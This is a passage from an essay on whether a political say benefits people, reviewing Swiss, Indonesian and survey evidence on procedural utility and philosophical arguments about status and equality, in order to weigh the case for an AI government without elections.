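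Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen told Swissinfo that the effect on everyday happiness disappears once the analysis includes satisfaction with democracy. Her paper with Adrian Vatter suggests that language matters more. Strong rights still went with higher life satisfaction when the model included both kinds of satisfaction, and the link disappeared only after they added the cultural and financial controls. She also doubts the effect because politics is a side issue in most people's lives, which seems right.

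These methods could easily miss a small benefit, because rights and language overlap so much that adjusting for language leaves little variation in rights to study. But the results remove most of the reason to believe in a large one.

### Moving decisions out of town

A better test would follow the same people as their say changes, because their language and upbringing stay the same. Between 2000 and 2012, 19 of Switzerland's 26 cantons took over some responsibilities from their municipalities, mostly for schools, health and social services. The municipalities' share of public spending in these cantons fell from about 49% to 45%. *Distaste for Centralization* (Flèche 2015) used the Swiss Household Panel to compare how people's satisfaction changed in cantons that had centralized and in cantons that hadn't yet or never did.

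Life satisfaction fell by about 0.04 points on a scale from 0 to 10, or 3% of a standard deviation. That is about the same as one person in 26 answering one point lower. Becoming unemployed lowered it about 13 times as much. When Flèche repeated the analysis as if the reforms had happened three years earlier, the effect disappeared, so it doesn't seem to come from a decline that was already under way.

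People didn't become less satisfied with public spending, their health or their finances. But those on the electoral register rated their political influence about 0.2 points lower, on a scale where the average was 3.8, and became less interested in politics. The fall in life satisfaction was also larger among people on the register, in very small municipalities, and where voters had only narrowly approved the reform. Flèche concludes that people were unhappy about losing influence over decisions rather than about the decisions themselves.

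This is the best Swiss evidence for procedural utility, and the pattern is what we would expect if the effect were real. The comparisons between groups are less convincing than the main result, because Flèche made 23 of them and about two would probably pass her loosest test by chance. The published version, Flèche (2021), *The Welfare Consequences of Centralization*, reaches the same conclusion and also finds that local political participation fell.

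From the third year after a reform, the effect was close to zero and no longer statistically significant. Perhaps people got used to the change or noticed that the cantons ran the schools well. This is encouraging for the little-influence argument, because people felt the loss of some of their say only slightly and apparently not for long.

However, they had lost very little. If the canton takes over the decision about Dana's bridge, she and her neighbours can still vote in cantonal elections and launch a cantonal referendum. The town loses collective influence, but the canton's citizens as a whole keep theirs. An AI government that abolished elections would take collective influence away from both the town and the canton's citizens.

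By contrast, *How do citizens perceive centralization reforms?* finds no fall in life satisfaction after the 2016 merger of French regions. Satisfaction even rose in regions that a stronger neighbour absorbed. Unemployment also fell faster in the merged regions, so people may have disliked losing their old region but gained more from the economy. Or they may never have cared much about regional government. Either way, centralisation doesn't always make people less satisfied, and good results may make up for a smaller say.

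### Does taking part help?

People might get procedural utility from taking part, such as by voting or going to a meeting, rather than from having the right to. Frey and Stutzer tested this in their 2004 paper, using turnout in 45 national ballots held from 1992 to 1994. People in cantons with high turnout were no more satisfied than others. Among cantons with the same rights, those that held more ballots of their own had, if anything, less satisfied residents, perhaps because they had more to argue about. Frey and Stutzer suggest that a right matters to people all year, while using it takes only a few hours.

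Voters often report higher life satisfaction than non-voters. Rebecca Weitz-Shapiro and Matthew Winters found this in *The Link Between Voting and Life Satisfaction in Latin America* (2011), but they concluded that satisfaction probably leads people to vote, rather than the other way round. Someone who is depressed or has just lost her home may not vote, so voters would be more satisfied even if voting did nothing for them.

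Panel studies can show whether participation or satisfaction changed first. André Pirralha used panels from the Netherlands and Germany to test whether people became more satisfied after they took part in politics, and found no substantive effect. *They are Doing Well, but is it by Doing Good?* (Lühr, Pavlova and Luhmann, 2022) compared political volunteers with other volunteers. Volunteering generally had little effect on wellbeing, but political volunteering lowered it among older people.

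So taking part in politics probably doesn't make the average person more satisfied with life, but it could still benefit some of those who do it. Suppose a woman who loves singing joins a choir and her tone-deaf brother stays at home. They may be equally satisfied, but she would lose something if the choir closed. Frey and Stutzer make the same point about voters, who vote because it suits them. To measure what people gain from voting, researchers would need something that makes them vote whether or not they want to, such as compulsory voting. Only one Swiss canton, Schaffhausen, has it, which is too few for a test.

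### Drawing lots for the method of decision

Researchers can avoid the problems of the Swiss studies by choosing at random who gets a say. Benjamin Olken did this in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010), an experiment with 49 Indonesian villages. Each village had money from a development programme to spend on a project, such as a road or a water supply. In some villages, representatives chose the project at meetings, which was the usual method. In the others, all adults could vote directly. Random assignment should have made the two groups similar in culture, income and village politics.

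Villagers were much more satisfied with the programme when they had voted directly on projects. They also knew more about the project, expected to benefit more from it, and were more willing to contribute to it. Voting had a much smaller effect on which projects the villages chose, although there was some evidence that it moved the projects proposed by women to poorer areas. If both groups got roughly the same projects, the vote itself probably caused the difference in satisfaction.

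This is stronger evidence for procedural utility than anything from Switzerland. But Olken's main result is about satisfaction with a project, which can rise a lot without people becoming any more satisfied with their lives. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter found a similar pattern in Switzerland, where holding ballots seemed to affect people's opinion of democracy but not of their own lives.

The villages that didn't vote directly still had representatives who met and chose projects, so Olken's comparison is between a larger and a smaller say. The difference between having some say and having none might be greater. The villagers also believed, correctly, that their votes counted, so the experiment can't show whether a sham vote would have pleased them as much. Psychologists have studied that question with experiments on the feeling of control.

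If villagers are willing to contribute more to a road because they voted for it, an AI government that chose the best road by itself might find it harder to get people to maintain it. It could perhaps let people vote on matters like roads and make the important decisions itself. People might then keep much of the satisfaction that Olken measured while losing almost all of their influence.

### The unhappiness that politics causes

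Elections give people a political say, but they also make many people unhappy. Lamar Pierce, Todd Rogers and Jason Snyder studied the 2012 US presidential election in *Losing Hurts* (2016). Supporters of the losing side became much sadder after the result, while supporters of the winning side became hardly any happier. The losing side's happiness fell about twice as much as that of American parents after the Newtown school shooting, and the drop lasted about a week. If losing hurts much more than winning pleases, an election lowers total happiness for a few days whoever wins.

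People also feel this strain outside election nights. Kevin Smith, Matthew Hibbing and John Hibbing surveyed Americans in 2017 for *Friends, relatives, sanity, and health* (2019). Almost four in ten said politics was a source of stress in their lives, and about one in five said they had lost sleep over it. These figures are self-reported, and someone who sleeps badly may blame the news when the cause is something else. The survey also took place soon after an unusually bitter election. But even if the true figures are half as large, politics would be making tens of millions of Americans feel worse.

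A supporter of the little-influence argument can therefore claim that some people would be better off without elections. Someone who lies awake over the polls might sleep well under an AI government that ignored polls. If we measure welfare only by people's moods, we have to weigh this benefit against whatever procedural utility they would lose.

Abolishing elections might not end the distress that politics causes, for two reasons. First, much of the distress is about what governments do, and there would still be taxes, wars and abortion laws. A woman who hates a new law under an AI government would have the same grievance as before and no next election in which to vote against it. Second, distress can motivate people to act. Brett Ford, Matthew Feinberg and colleagues asked people to keep daily records of their reactions to politics for *The Political Is Personal* (2023). On days when politics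 upset people more, they felt worse but were more motivated to act. When they calmed themselves down, for instance by distracting themselves, they felt better but were less motivated. Each person may gain by switching off the news, but if everyone does it, the government has less to fear from them.

*Satisfaction With Democracy* finds that direct democracy doesn't generally make people more satisfied with their political system, but it does narrow the gap in satisfaction between people who voted for the winning parties and people who voted for the losing ones. The losing side benefits, likely because people whose party is out of power for years, and who have the most reason to feel they have no say, can still win a referendum now and then.

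### Comparing more say with none

Nearly all of these studies compare people who have some say with people who have a bit more. Geneva's citizens have the weakest political rights in Switzerland, but they elect their government and can launch initiatives, which is more than the citizens of many other democracies can do. Even if Frey and Stutzer's estimate were exactly right, we couldn't extrapolate from it to the effect of algocracy, under which people would have no say.

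Foreigners are the closest thing to a group without a say in these studies. They were about half a point less satisfied with life than Swiss citizens in both the 1992 and 2006 surveys, after the usual adjustments, but immigrants differ from citizens in so many other ways that we can't attribute the gap to the vote. More surprisingly, Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter found that foreigners were more satisfied than citizens with how Swiss democracy works, also by about half a point. So people can be quite content with a government they have no part in choosing.

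This partly supports the little-influence argument, but like the foreign nurse in Brazil, these foreigners may benefit from their neighbours' votes. Many also chose to come to Switzerland, often from places with worse governments, and most could leave. Under an AI government, nobody would have neighbours who could vote, and if such governments became common, there might be nowhere else to go.

Comparisons between countries cover a much wider range, from dictatorships to old democracies, but are hard to interpret. Fischer cites studies of about 40 nations in which people in more democratic countries were happier, though the link disappeared when researchers adjusted for national income. Other research, on 28 countries surveyed in 1998, found that the link remained after adjusting for income, language and religion, and was stronger in established democracies. Adjusting for income could also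 hide part of the benefit if democracy makes countries richer, as some of the growth studies suggest, and the extra income makes people happier.

All this evidence also depends on what people tell interviewers about their lives. The answers are informative, since people who report high satisfaction smile more and are less likely to kill themselves. But people adapt to losses. Flèche cites research on disability in which a third to a half of the initial fall in wellbeing wears off over time. That recovery doesn't show that the disability matters less. Three years after their towns lost control of the schools, the Swiss voters were as satisfied as before. They may have suffered no lasting harm, or they may have stopped thinking about a harm that remained.

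How much this matters depends on the theory of welfare. For a hedonist, a loss no longer harms people once they have completely got over it, and the evidence so far suggests that a modest reduction in people's say does them little harm. On desire and objective list theories, a loss can harm people who no longer notice it, and surveys like these would not measure that harm.

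## Feeling in control without being in control

P3 allows that having a say may add a feeling to people's lives. Dana had this feeling in the town with the crooked mayor, where she had no influence but enjoyed believing that she did. People can also have influence without believing that they do, or know that they have it without enjoying it. A Brazilian mother who thinks all politicians are the same may still have helped to fund a clinic, because a machine counted her vote. A juror knows that she influences whether a man goes to prison, and she may hate having that influence.

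If having a political say benefits people only because they enjoy believing they have one, an AI government could give them the same benefit by holding elections and ignoring the results.

### How many people have the feeling

Most people in rich democracies still don't seem to feel they have a political say. Only 31% told the OECD that their political system lets people like them have one. In the 19 countries with figures for all three survey years, the share barely changed, from 31% in 2021 and 2023 to 32% in 2025, according to the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026). The share was 38% among people who support a governing party and 25% among those who don't. People in both groups have one vote each, so the feeling probably has something to do with being on the winning side.

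The Pew Research Center (2024) reports that more than eight in ten Americans believe most elected officials don't care what people like them think. The median across 24 countries was 74%. Only 40% gave a similar answer to the OECD, but its respondents were picking barriers from a list, which usually produces lower numbers than asking about one thing directly.

The Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people around the world about AI, put similar questions to 1,103 people in 69 countries. When asked what stops them from having a say in community decisions, 48.7% chose the answer that their view wouldn't change anything, and 45.8% felt that their opinion mattered "a little" or "not at all" in the setting they cared about most. The project recruited people online and 67% were under 35, so these figures don't represent world opinion, but they are consistent with the others.

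In the EU survey mentioned earlier, 83% of people were satisfied with their quality of life, while 52% of the OECD's respondents were not confident that they have a say. If both figures held in one population, at least 35% of it (83 + 52 − 100) would be satisfied with life without being confident that they have a say. Feeling that they have a say can't be what sustains those people's welfare.

This helps the little-influence argument in one way, since people can't lose a feeling they don't have. But it also means that we can learn little from surveys of the feeling about what influence does for people. For example, the Brazilian mother's clinic stays open whether or not she believes her vote had anything to do with it.

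### Plants in a nursing home

Feeling in control might do people a lot of good even when they aren't, as psychologists have long suspected. In the 1970s, Perlmuter and Monty reviewed experiments on humans and animals and concluded that even an illusion of control improves performance in many situations. But doing better at a task doesn't necessarily mean having a better life. The best-known evidence on whether feeling in control improves people's lives comes from a nursing home in Connecticut.

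*The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (Langer and Rodin, 1976) compared residents on two floors of a nursing home. The administrator told one floor that they were responsible for themselves. These residents could make more of their own choices, and each had a plant to look after. She told the other floor that the staff were responsible for them, and the staff watered their plants. The residents with more responsibility became more alert and active and had a greater sense of wellbeing. Eighteen months later, 7 of 47 in that group had died, compared with 13 of 44 in the other.

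The deaths made the study famous, but the statistics were wrong. The researchers first reported a z-score of 3.14, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation, and later corrected it to 1.73. The psychologist Christopher Green (2014) points out that with the corrected figure, a gap this large would turn up about 8 times in 100 even if the treatment did nothing. Another psychologist, James Coyne, found 848 citations of the study and six of the correction, according to *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* in McKnight's.

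A study of 91 people could easily miss a real effect on deaths, so Mike Hall goes too far in *Hotels and houseplants* when he concludes that there was none. His more serious complaint is that Langer and Rodin assigned the treatments to floors, not to individual residents, so a kinder nurse or a sunnier corridor on one floor would look exactly like the effect of responsibility. The questionnaire results are also thin, with 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51%, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*.

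Later research has more participants but mostly can't show cause and effect. Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences*, pooled 18 studies of people in care homes and found a correlation of 0.33 between feeling autonomous and being well. This is fairly large for psychology, but healthier residents may feel more autonomous because they can do more for themselves. The review found only two randomised trials. One reduced residents' anxiety and the other got them to exercise more.

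Even if all these results are right, they don't show that an illusion of control would be enough. The residents in Connecticut really could make more choices. To test the feeling alone, the administrator would have had to give a third floor the same encouraging talk and then quietly ignore its residents' choices.

### Paying to decide

Economists have tried to measure how much people value control by seeing what they will give up for it. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) ran an experiment with participants who were mostly students in Zurich. Some of them, called principals, had the right to make a decision about a project and could keep it or hand it to another participant, the agent. Whoever held the decision chose between two versions of the project, one better for the principal and the other better for the agent, and paid to raise its chance of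 success.

Each principal had to name the lowest chance of success at which she would let the agent decide. If she answered honestly, she was indifferent at that point between deciding and handing over the decision. Later she put a price on several plain lotteries, without knowing that they came from her own earlier choices. One lottery matched the odds and payoffs of keeping the decision, and another matched those of handing it over at her minimum.

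Suppose, with invented figures, that she values the lottery from keeping the decision at 150 points and the one from handing it over at 175. Earlier, she had treated keeping the decision and handing it over as equally good. The lotteries differ from those earlier options only in leaving out who decides, so deciding for herself must have been worth about 25 points to her.

On average, principals valued the lottery they got by handing over the decision 16.7% more, and 83% of the 69 principals valued it more. The premium they put on control was larger when more money was at stake and when the agent's interests were closer to the principal's. So people don't seem to want control only as protection against someone with different interests, and they might be no readier to hand decisions to a well-meaning AI.

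In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), people chose whether to bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Based on their own beliefs about the chances, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money. They actually did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15% of expected earnings to bet on themselves.

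### From quizzes to ballots

These experiments are better evidence for a value in control than the nursing-home study is, but they are about private choices. Participants who bet on themselves determine their own payoffs, whereas a voter shares the decision with millions of others and will almost certainly never decide an election. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports experiments in France and Japan that tested whether people value control because they desire power, independence from others or self-reliance. Only the desire for self-reliance had a significant effect. This makes the results harder to apply to voting, because voting means relying on other people.

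Groups may also value control differently from individuals. When economists gave teams a choice like the one Bartling and colleagues gave individuals, teams that agreed easily put little or no value on keeping control, while teams that argued valued it very highly. A national electorate is probably more like the teams that argued, though the teams were small enough for each member to affect the result.

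People may not need much control to be satisfied. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites a 2016 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people didn't want to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did unless they could change the predictions slightly. Since this influence was real, the study is evidence that people like having a little influence, but it doesn't show that the illusion of influence would also please them.

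The Collective Intelligence Project came closest to asking about collective control in its survey. While 36.6% of respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide community matters for them, and only 8.4% wanted a human to. About half preferred an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than people, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Many people therefore seem to want a say for reasons other than better decisions. But the survey respondents didn't have to pay to express this preference, whereas participants in the economists' experiments did.

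### Two countries

Two imaginary countries, Verland and Norrin, have the same clinics, taxes and laws, and equally contented citizens. Both hold elections every four years. Officials in Verland count the votes, while officials in Norrin burn the ballots and announce a winner picked by a small committee. So far the committee has always picked the candidate who would have won, and only its members and the few officials who burn the ballots know that the votes aren't counted. Are Norrin's citizens any worse off?

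Hedonists, and anyone else who thinks that only mental states matter to welfare, have to say that being in control makes a person's life no better than merely feeling in control, if the experience is the same. That includes people who hold a version of the desire theory on which it is enough to believe that you are getting what you want.

On the standard desire theory, whether citizens are better off in Verland depends on what they want. A woman who wants her own ballot to decide an election will almost certainly not get that in either country. If she wants to choose the government together with the other voters, she gets that only in Verland. Someone who cares only about the roads is equally well off in either country. A cynic in Verland who wants votes to count gets what he wants even though he is sure they don't, so he is better off than he thinks.

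On objective list theories, everyone in Norrin, including the neighbour, is worse off if sharing in self-government is on the list. If self-government isn't on the list but knowledge is, they are still worse off, because they are wrong about how their country works. This loss seems small, since most people are wrong about a lot of things. On a hybrid theory, the woman who stays up to watch the results with her friends would suffer a real loss, because what she is celebrating didn't happen.

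Nozick's experience machine is the usual argument against the hedonist here, since Norrin's elections are a small version of it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of people in one study and 71% in another wouldn't plug in. But their reasons may have little to do with the value of reality. About a third of those who refused in the first study seemed not to accept the scenario as described, for example because they worried that the machine would break down. Others cited responsibilities to other people, which is a moral reason rather than one about their own welfare.

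People also tend to prefer whatever situation they are already in. Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave, and in one version only 13% chose reality. In another study, 55% said that a stranger who had already spent half her life in the machine should choose the machine. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard again argues that biases like this one, along with risk aversion, may explain why people refuse to plug in.

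Verland and Norrin avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to move from one to the other and there is no machine to break. They resemble later examples in which two lives feel exactly the same from the inside but only one is what it seems. In Shelly Kagan's version, a businessman dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they were all deceiving him for their own gain. Most people think his life went worse than that of a man who really was loved. In Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), more than 90% of participants chose a real life for a stranger over a simulated one that felt the same. But the study didn't let them answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say.

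Two objections apply to Norrin as well. First, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that moral judgments distort our answers to such cases. We may be reacting to the committee's dishonesty, which wrongs the citizens whether or not it makes their lives go worse. The second objection is what philosophers call the freebie problem. Nobody can be completely sure that hedonism is true, so if a real say has no downside, it makes sense to prefer it just in case. Preferring Verland is then hardly any evidence of how much the say is worth.

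Adding money to the comparison would help show how much people value a real say. Suppose everyone in Norrin is $500 a year richer. Someone who would still rather live in Verland, purely for her own sake, must think a real say is worth more than $500 a year to her. Most people would probably choose Verland if the difference were $5 and Norrin if it were $50,000. The intuition that something is missing in Norrin seems sound, but the loss could still be quite small.

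### Finding out

Norrin's secret might go undiscovered for a long time. In laboratory experiments where pressing a button may turn on a light, people usually notice when the button gives them more control. They see the result at once and can try again. A voter gets one try every few years, and one ballot almost never decides an election, so an election looks the same to her whether or not anyone counted her vote.

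Voters together are harder to fool. An exit poll of 10,000 randomly chosen voters, if they answer honestly, should usually be within about one point of the true result. If 55% of those polled voted for a candidate and the committee announces that she got 48%, people will want to know why. So the lie is fairly safe while the committee agrees with the voters, and most likely to come out when it overrules them, which is when Norrin's citizens most need a say.

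The discovery would probably be painful, and it would also reduce trust in the government. In the OECD's survey, 69% of people who feel that they have a say trust their national government, compared with 22% of those who don't. If everyone in the first group lost that feeling and their trust fell to the second group's level, overall trust would fall from 40% to about 25%. This assumes that the feeling causes the trust, which is doubtful, since people who already trust their government may be more likely to think it listens. But the calculation also leaves out the anger Norrin's citizens would feel about the lie itself.

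For a hedonist, the harm to Norrin's citizens begins on the day they find out that they were deceived. People who discover a deception don't usually see it that way. A man who learns that his wife has been unfaithful for ten years is upset about the ten years, and he may be glad to know. This is a reason to doubt hedonism, though a hedonist can reply that our dislike of being deceived is a useful learned habit that we apply even to harmless deceptions.

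### Sour grapes

An AI government could openly abolish elections, and people might still be content. They wouldn't be deceived about how much say they had. But as with the Swiss whose towns lost some powers, their contentment could mean either that they had lost nothing that mattered to them or that they had stopped wanting what they couldn't have.

The philosopher Jon Elster examined the second possibility in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's preference changed without his noticing because the grapes were out of reach, not because he learned something about them or deliberately trained himself to want less. Elster called this an adaptive preference, and thought it was poor evidence that the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes.

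Amartya Sen similarly argued that people who have been poor or mistreated all their lives often learn to expect little and take pleasure in small things, so a survey of their satisfaction can miss how badly off they are. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) he cites a survey of health in Bengal in 1944, the year after the famine. Nearly half of the widowers said that they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with under 3% of the widows. A government that relied on these answers would have directed medical care to the men, even though widows were among the most deprived people in India at the time.

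The widows were wrong, or at least silent, about something a doctor could check, but no examination can show whether a contented citizen is worse off for lacking a political say. The comparison therefore shows that contented people without a vote may still have lost something, but not that they have. People can also adapt without being mistaken. A runner who injures her knee and takes up chess may come to love it, and it would be wrong to tell her that she is only pretending.

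Elster's fable suggests a way to tell the difference, which is to see whether the fox still refuses the grapes when he can reach them. People who could vote but don't are in this position, so their indifference looks more like a real preference. In the OECD's survey, around 30% of those who hadn't taken part in a given political activity said that they had chosen not to. They were more likely than others to say that politics didn't interest them. But when the OECD asked what keeps people like them from having a say, their most common answer, like everyone else's, was that elected officials don't care what people like them want. Some of them may never have tried to have a say because they are sure that they wouldn't get one.

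Under an AI government without elections, the equivalent test would be to bring elections back and see whether people voted. If most didn't bother, that would be fairly good evidence that they hadn't lost much. But the AI would have to be willing to run the test, and after a generation or two most participants would never have voted before.

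## The vote as a sign of equal standing

Most people who skip elections would still be angry if an official struck them off the electoral register and left all their neighbours on it. They would lose almost no influence, and none that they were using, but they would take it as an insult. Brennan calls the reasoning behind this reaction the Status Argument:

1. Social respect and self-respect are valuable to each person.
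2. Without the political liberties, people can't have this respect, or are unlikely to.
3. So the political liberties are valuable to the people who hold them.

A person has social respect when others regard her as valuable and as having a high enough moral standing, and self-respect when she regards herself that way. On any theory of welfare, it is hard to deny that both kinds of respect make her life better. Contempt hurts, nearly everyone wants to avoid it, and self-respect plausibly belongs on a list of objective goods. If having the vote helps people gain or keep this respect, it is worth having even if it never changes what a government does.

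The best-known version comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and later books. He thought that people's self-respect depends partly on how public institutions treat them, and that when some citizens lack the political liberties, everyone is encouraged to see them as inferior. But *One Person, at Least One Vote?* quotes a passage in which he compares the state to a ship and allows that, on certain assumptions, giving some people more votes than others "may be perfectly just." That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people need equal votes to respect themselves.

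### Red scarves

Brennan imagines a country where people see a red scarf from the government as the mark of full membership. The government gives scarves to everyone except gay people. Gay people would rightly conclude that the government considers them inferior, other people would tend to look down on them, and they would have good reason to march in the streets for scarves. But the scarves matter only because people have a bad habit of thinking that a person's worth depends on having one, when it doesn't.

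He thinks the same is true of the vote. People treat a country as a club and the vote as full membership, but they could treat the vote like a hairdressing licence. Nobody thinks less of people who don't have one. In a better world, he argues, people would see even a president as merely the chief administrator of public goods. He blames reverence for power for much harm. Henry VIII fought wars for prestige that were never going to make his subjects richer, and many countries denied women and ethnic minorities the vote to mark them as inferior.

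Brennan still calls this the strongest argument for the personal value of the political liberties, and says he doesn't exactly refute it. He accepts the second premise as a description of how people now think, which matters because P3 is about real people's lives. Banknotes are valuable only because people accept them, but a woman who loses her savings is still poor. Likewise, a citizen who alone loses the vote today loses something valuable, even if the custom behind it is silly. But his reply suggests that the loss would shrink if people stopped thinking this way, as they might after living for a while under an AI government.

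### Power, position and expression

The philosophers González-Ricoy and Queralt (2018), in *Political Liberties and Social Equality*, reply that a vote differs from a scarf because it is a share of power. Governments make decisions about people's health care, marriages and travel, and send armed officials to enforce them, and people can escape only by emigrating. In a country where only men vote, men can impose such decisions on a woman and she has no legal way to stop them. That would still be true if everyone stopped caring about votes, whereas a person without a scarf would lose nothing if everyone stopped caring about scarves.

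One man's vote gives him almost no power over any particular woman. González-Ricoy and Queralt agree, but think that status comes from being able to take part in what voters do together, much as an art restorer gains status from helping to restore a cathedral. To test this, they imagine a scheme that takes the vote from a random 1% of citizens. A woman who loses her vote is as likely as before to get the policies she wants, because women as a group keep their power. They think her status still falls, as it would for a scientist who lost her licence in a random 1% cut. The comparison is imperfect because the scientist also loses her living. People might also resent a fair lottery much less than a decision to exclude them in particular.

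Votes also affect status through position, meaning how much power a person has compared with others. Suppose everyone in a society of 100 people can vote except John, and a new law then limits the vote to 30 of the others. John has no power in either case, but 30 people can now rule over him instead of 99, and he is level with the other 69. González-Ricoy and Queralt conclude that his status has improved, though the society as a whole is much less equal. The 30 voters have gained power, because each vote counts for more when fewer people vote.

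Finally, a government can express an attitude by denying someone the vote. Brennan imagines Amy, who dreams of running a pet-grooming business and has no interest in politics. Taking away her vote wouldn't interfere with her plans, but González-Ricoy and Queralt think the government would be publicly treating her as unfit to help govern other people, and her sense of justice as not worth consulting. How insulting an exclusion is depends partly on the government's reasons. Excluding women for being too emotional to make sound political decisions, as opponents of women's suffrage argued for doing, is more insulting than excluding people who never had a chance to go to school. But González-Ricoy and Queralt think every exclusion is at least somewhat offensive.

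The philosopher Steven Wall objects that a government could secure equal status in other ways, such as by giving everyone the same civil liberties and a fair share of wealth. González-Ricoy and Queralt answer that if people need the vote to be fully equal, no substitute can be enough. This answer leaves open how far people without the vote fall short of full equality. They accept that someone without the vote may have higher overall standing than a voter with little money or schooling. For example, a foreign banker in Zurich may well have more standing than a Swiss cleaner.

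They also assume that social equality is valuable without explaining why. It could be valuable because justice requires it, rather than because it makes each person's life better. A supporter of the little-influence argument could therefore accept everything they say about equality and still hold P3. To rule that out, we need the first premise of the status argument, that respect is good for the person who gets it.

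### Equality as the point of democracy

Some philosophers think equality is the main thing that makes democracy good. Many of them are relational egalitarians, who think equality is mostly about how people relate to one another rather than how much each of them has. Niko Kolodny (2023) argues in *The Pecking Order* that much of our political thinking comes from a concern that nobody should stand above or below anyone else. In earlier work, which Cox (2022) examines in *Democracy and Social Equality*, he identified three signs of a social hierarchy: some people have more power than others, some can count on others to obey them, and some get more deference because of their race, wealth or family. He imagined a society run by ascetic warriors who distribute everything fairly and gain nothing from their position, and he thought they would still be a superior class.

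Thomas Christiano, another philosopher, argues that a country that denies some people the vote is publicly treating their interests as less important. Everyone knows that people tend to give their own interests too much weight, and that a group with more power will therefore probably neglect everyone else.

Cox doubts that unequal power is enough to make people unequal. In his example, a country's faulty voting machines count the votes of half the citizens twice. Nobody ever finds out, and the fault doesn't change the results. One half has more power than the other, but nobody defers to anybody or feels inferior. Cox concludes that unequal power is bad mainly because people can use it to make others defer to them. He admits that this case doesn't refute Kolodny, who objects to greater power only when the people who have it aren't firmly disposed not to use it.

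This disagreement also applies to Norrin, where a secret committee picks the winners of elections. If Cox is right, the committee doesn't lower any citizen's standing as long as nobody knows about it. But the citizens may have another complaint. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that freedom requires non-domination, or not being subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does. Norrin's committee has that kind of power over every citizen. According to Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), people can lack this freedom without knowing it. Someone who learns only afterwards that another person had such power over her will see that she was badly placed all along.

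Elected officials pose a problem for the view that democracy is about equality, because a minister has far more power than a voter. *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?* (2018) argues that equality gives us reasons to prefer elected governments to oligarchy or hereditary monarchy, but that elected governments are still inherently problematic by the same standard. A supporter of P4 could go further and argue that AI rulers would merely replace the superiors citizens already have.

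Christiano answers that citizens and officials can be equals if citizens choose the society's aims and officials choose only the means. On this view, AI systems could also choose the means without making anyone unequal, though this would not be algocracy because citizens would still choose the aims. But Lovett (2021), in *Must Egalitarians Condemn Representative Democracy?*, points out that voters often care about the means. If most people want lower unemployment, officials shouldn't be free to ignore them just because low unemployment is only a means to something else.

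Lovett instead compares an official to a lawyer. Your lawyer has a lot of power over your case, but she isn't your superior, because she pleads guilty or not guilty as you tell her to. He concludes that power makes people unequal only when nobody else controls how they use it, so representatives don't stand above voters who control them in roughly equal shares. Voters don't need an opinion on everything to have this control. They control interest rates even if they have never thought about them, as long as the rates would change once they cared.

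But Lovett thinks that American voters' control is fairly loose. Two senators from the same state represent the same people, but they vote very differently if they belong to different parties. When a seat in Congress changes party, the new member's voting record is usually very different from the old one's. Voters could punish bad results instead, but in presidential elections they seem to respond to income growth in the last six months and ignore the years before. So American representatives stand, to some extent, above the people who elect them. Still, even weak control makes officials' power less objectionable than no control would. If Lovett is right, P4 is false for equality as well as for policy, because having rulers whom nobody could remove would be even less equal.

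### People without a vote

Some of the best evidence of how exclusion feels comes from people who were demanding the vote. Shklar's *American Citizenship* (1989) describes campaigners in 1820s Massachusetts who wanted to abolish the property requirement for voting. They admitted that the vote would have little practical effect, but said men without property wanted it because lacking it put them in the same position as Virginia's slaves. This was a wild exaggeration, and campaigners have reasons to exaggerate, but they evidently expected an argument about degradation, not policy, to persuade people.

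Shklar also shows a nastier side to the desire for standing. In 1821, the New Yorkers who had just extended the vote to white men without property took it away from free Black men. After the Civil War, Black men gained the right to vote but women didn't. The law had not changed for women, but all men could now vote, at least on paper, and many women resented it bitterly. This is the reverse of what happened to John. Much of the resentment was racist, and some white suffragists asked for the vote because they were more educated and refined than the men who had it. They were asking for rank as well as equality, which supports Brennan's complaint about what people do with badges.

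Shklar argues that getting the vote removed a stigma from women but didn't otherwise change their lives much. The fall in child deaths that Miller found suggests that Shklar underrates what the vote achieved. Even so, the stigma seems to have been a burden in itself.

Swiss women couldn't vote in national elections until 1971. In 1959, the country held a referendum on giving them the vote, and about two thirds of the voters, all of them men, said no. It is hard to think of a clearer public statement that women were not men's equals. A supporter of the little-influence argument might still say that these women were missing very little, because they lived in a rich and peaceful country and some of them campaigned against women's suffrage. But Swiss men also voted several times a year on laws that women had to obey, and until 1988 the marriage law made the husband the head of the family. The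 harm of lacking the vote is difficult to separate from the harm of laws like that, partly because men could keep such laws more easily while women had no vote.

Some American states bar people convicted of serious crimes from voting, in some cases long after they leave prison. A government can describe the ban as a punishment rather than a judgment of their abilities, but it still marks them as less than full citizens. A conviction also makes it harder to find a job or a flat, so the vote may be only a small part of the standing they lose. González-Ricoy and Queralt think that equality counts against such exclusions, but that other considerations might count for more.

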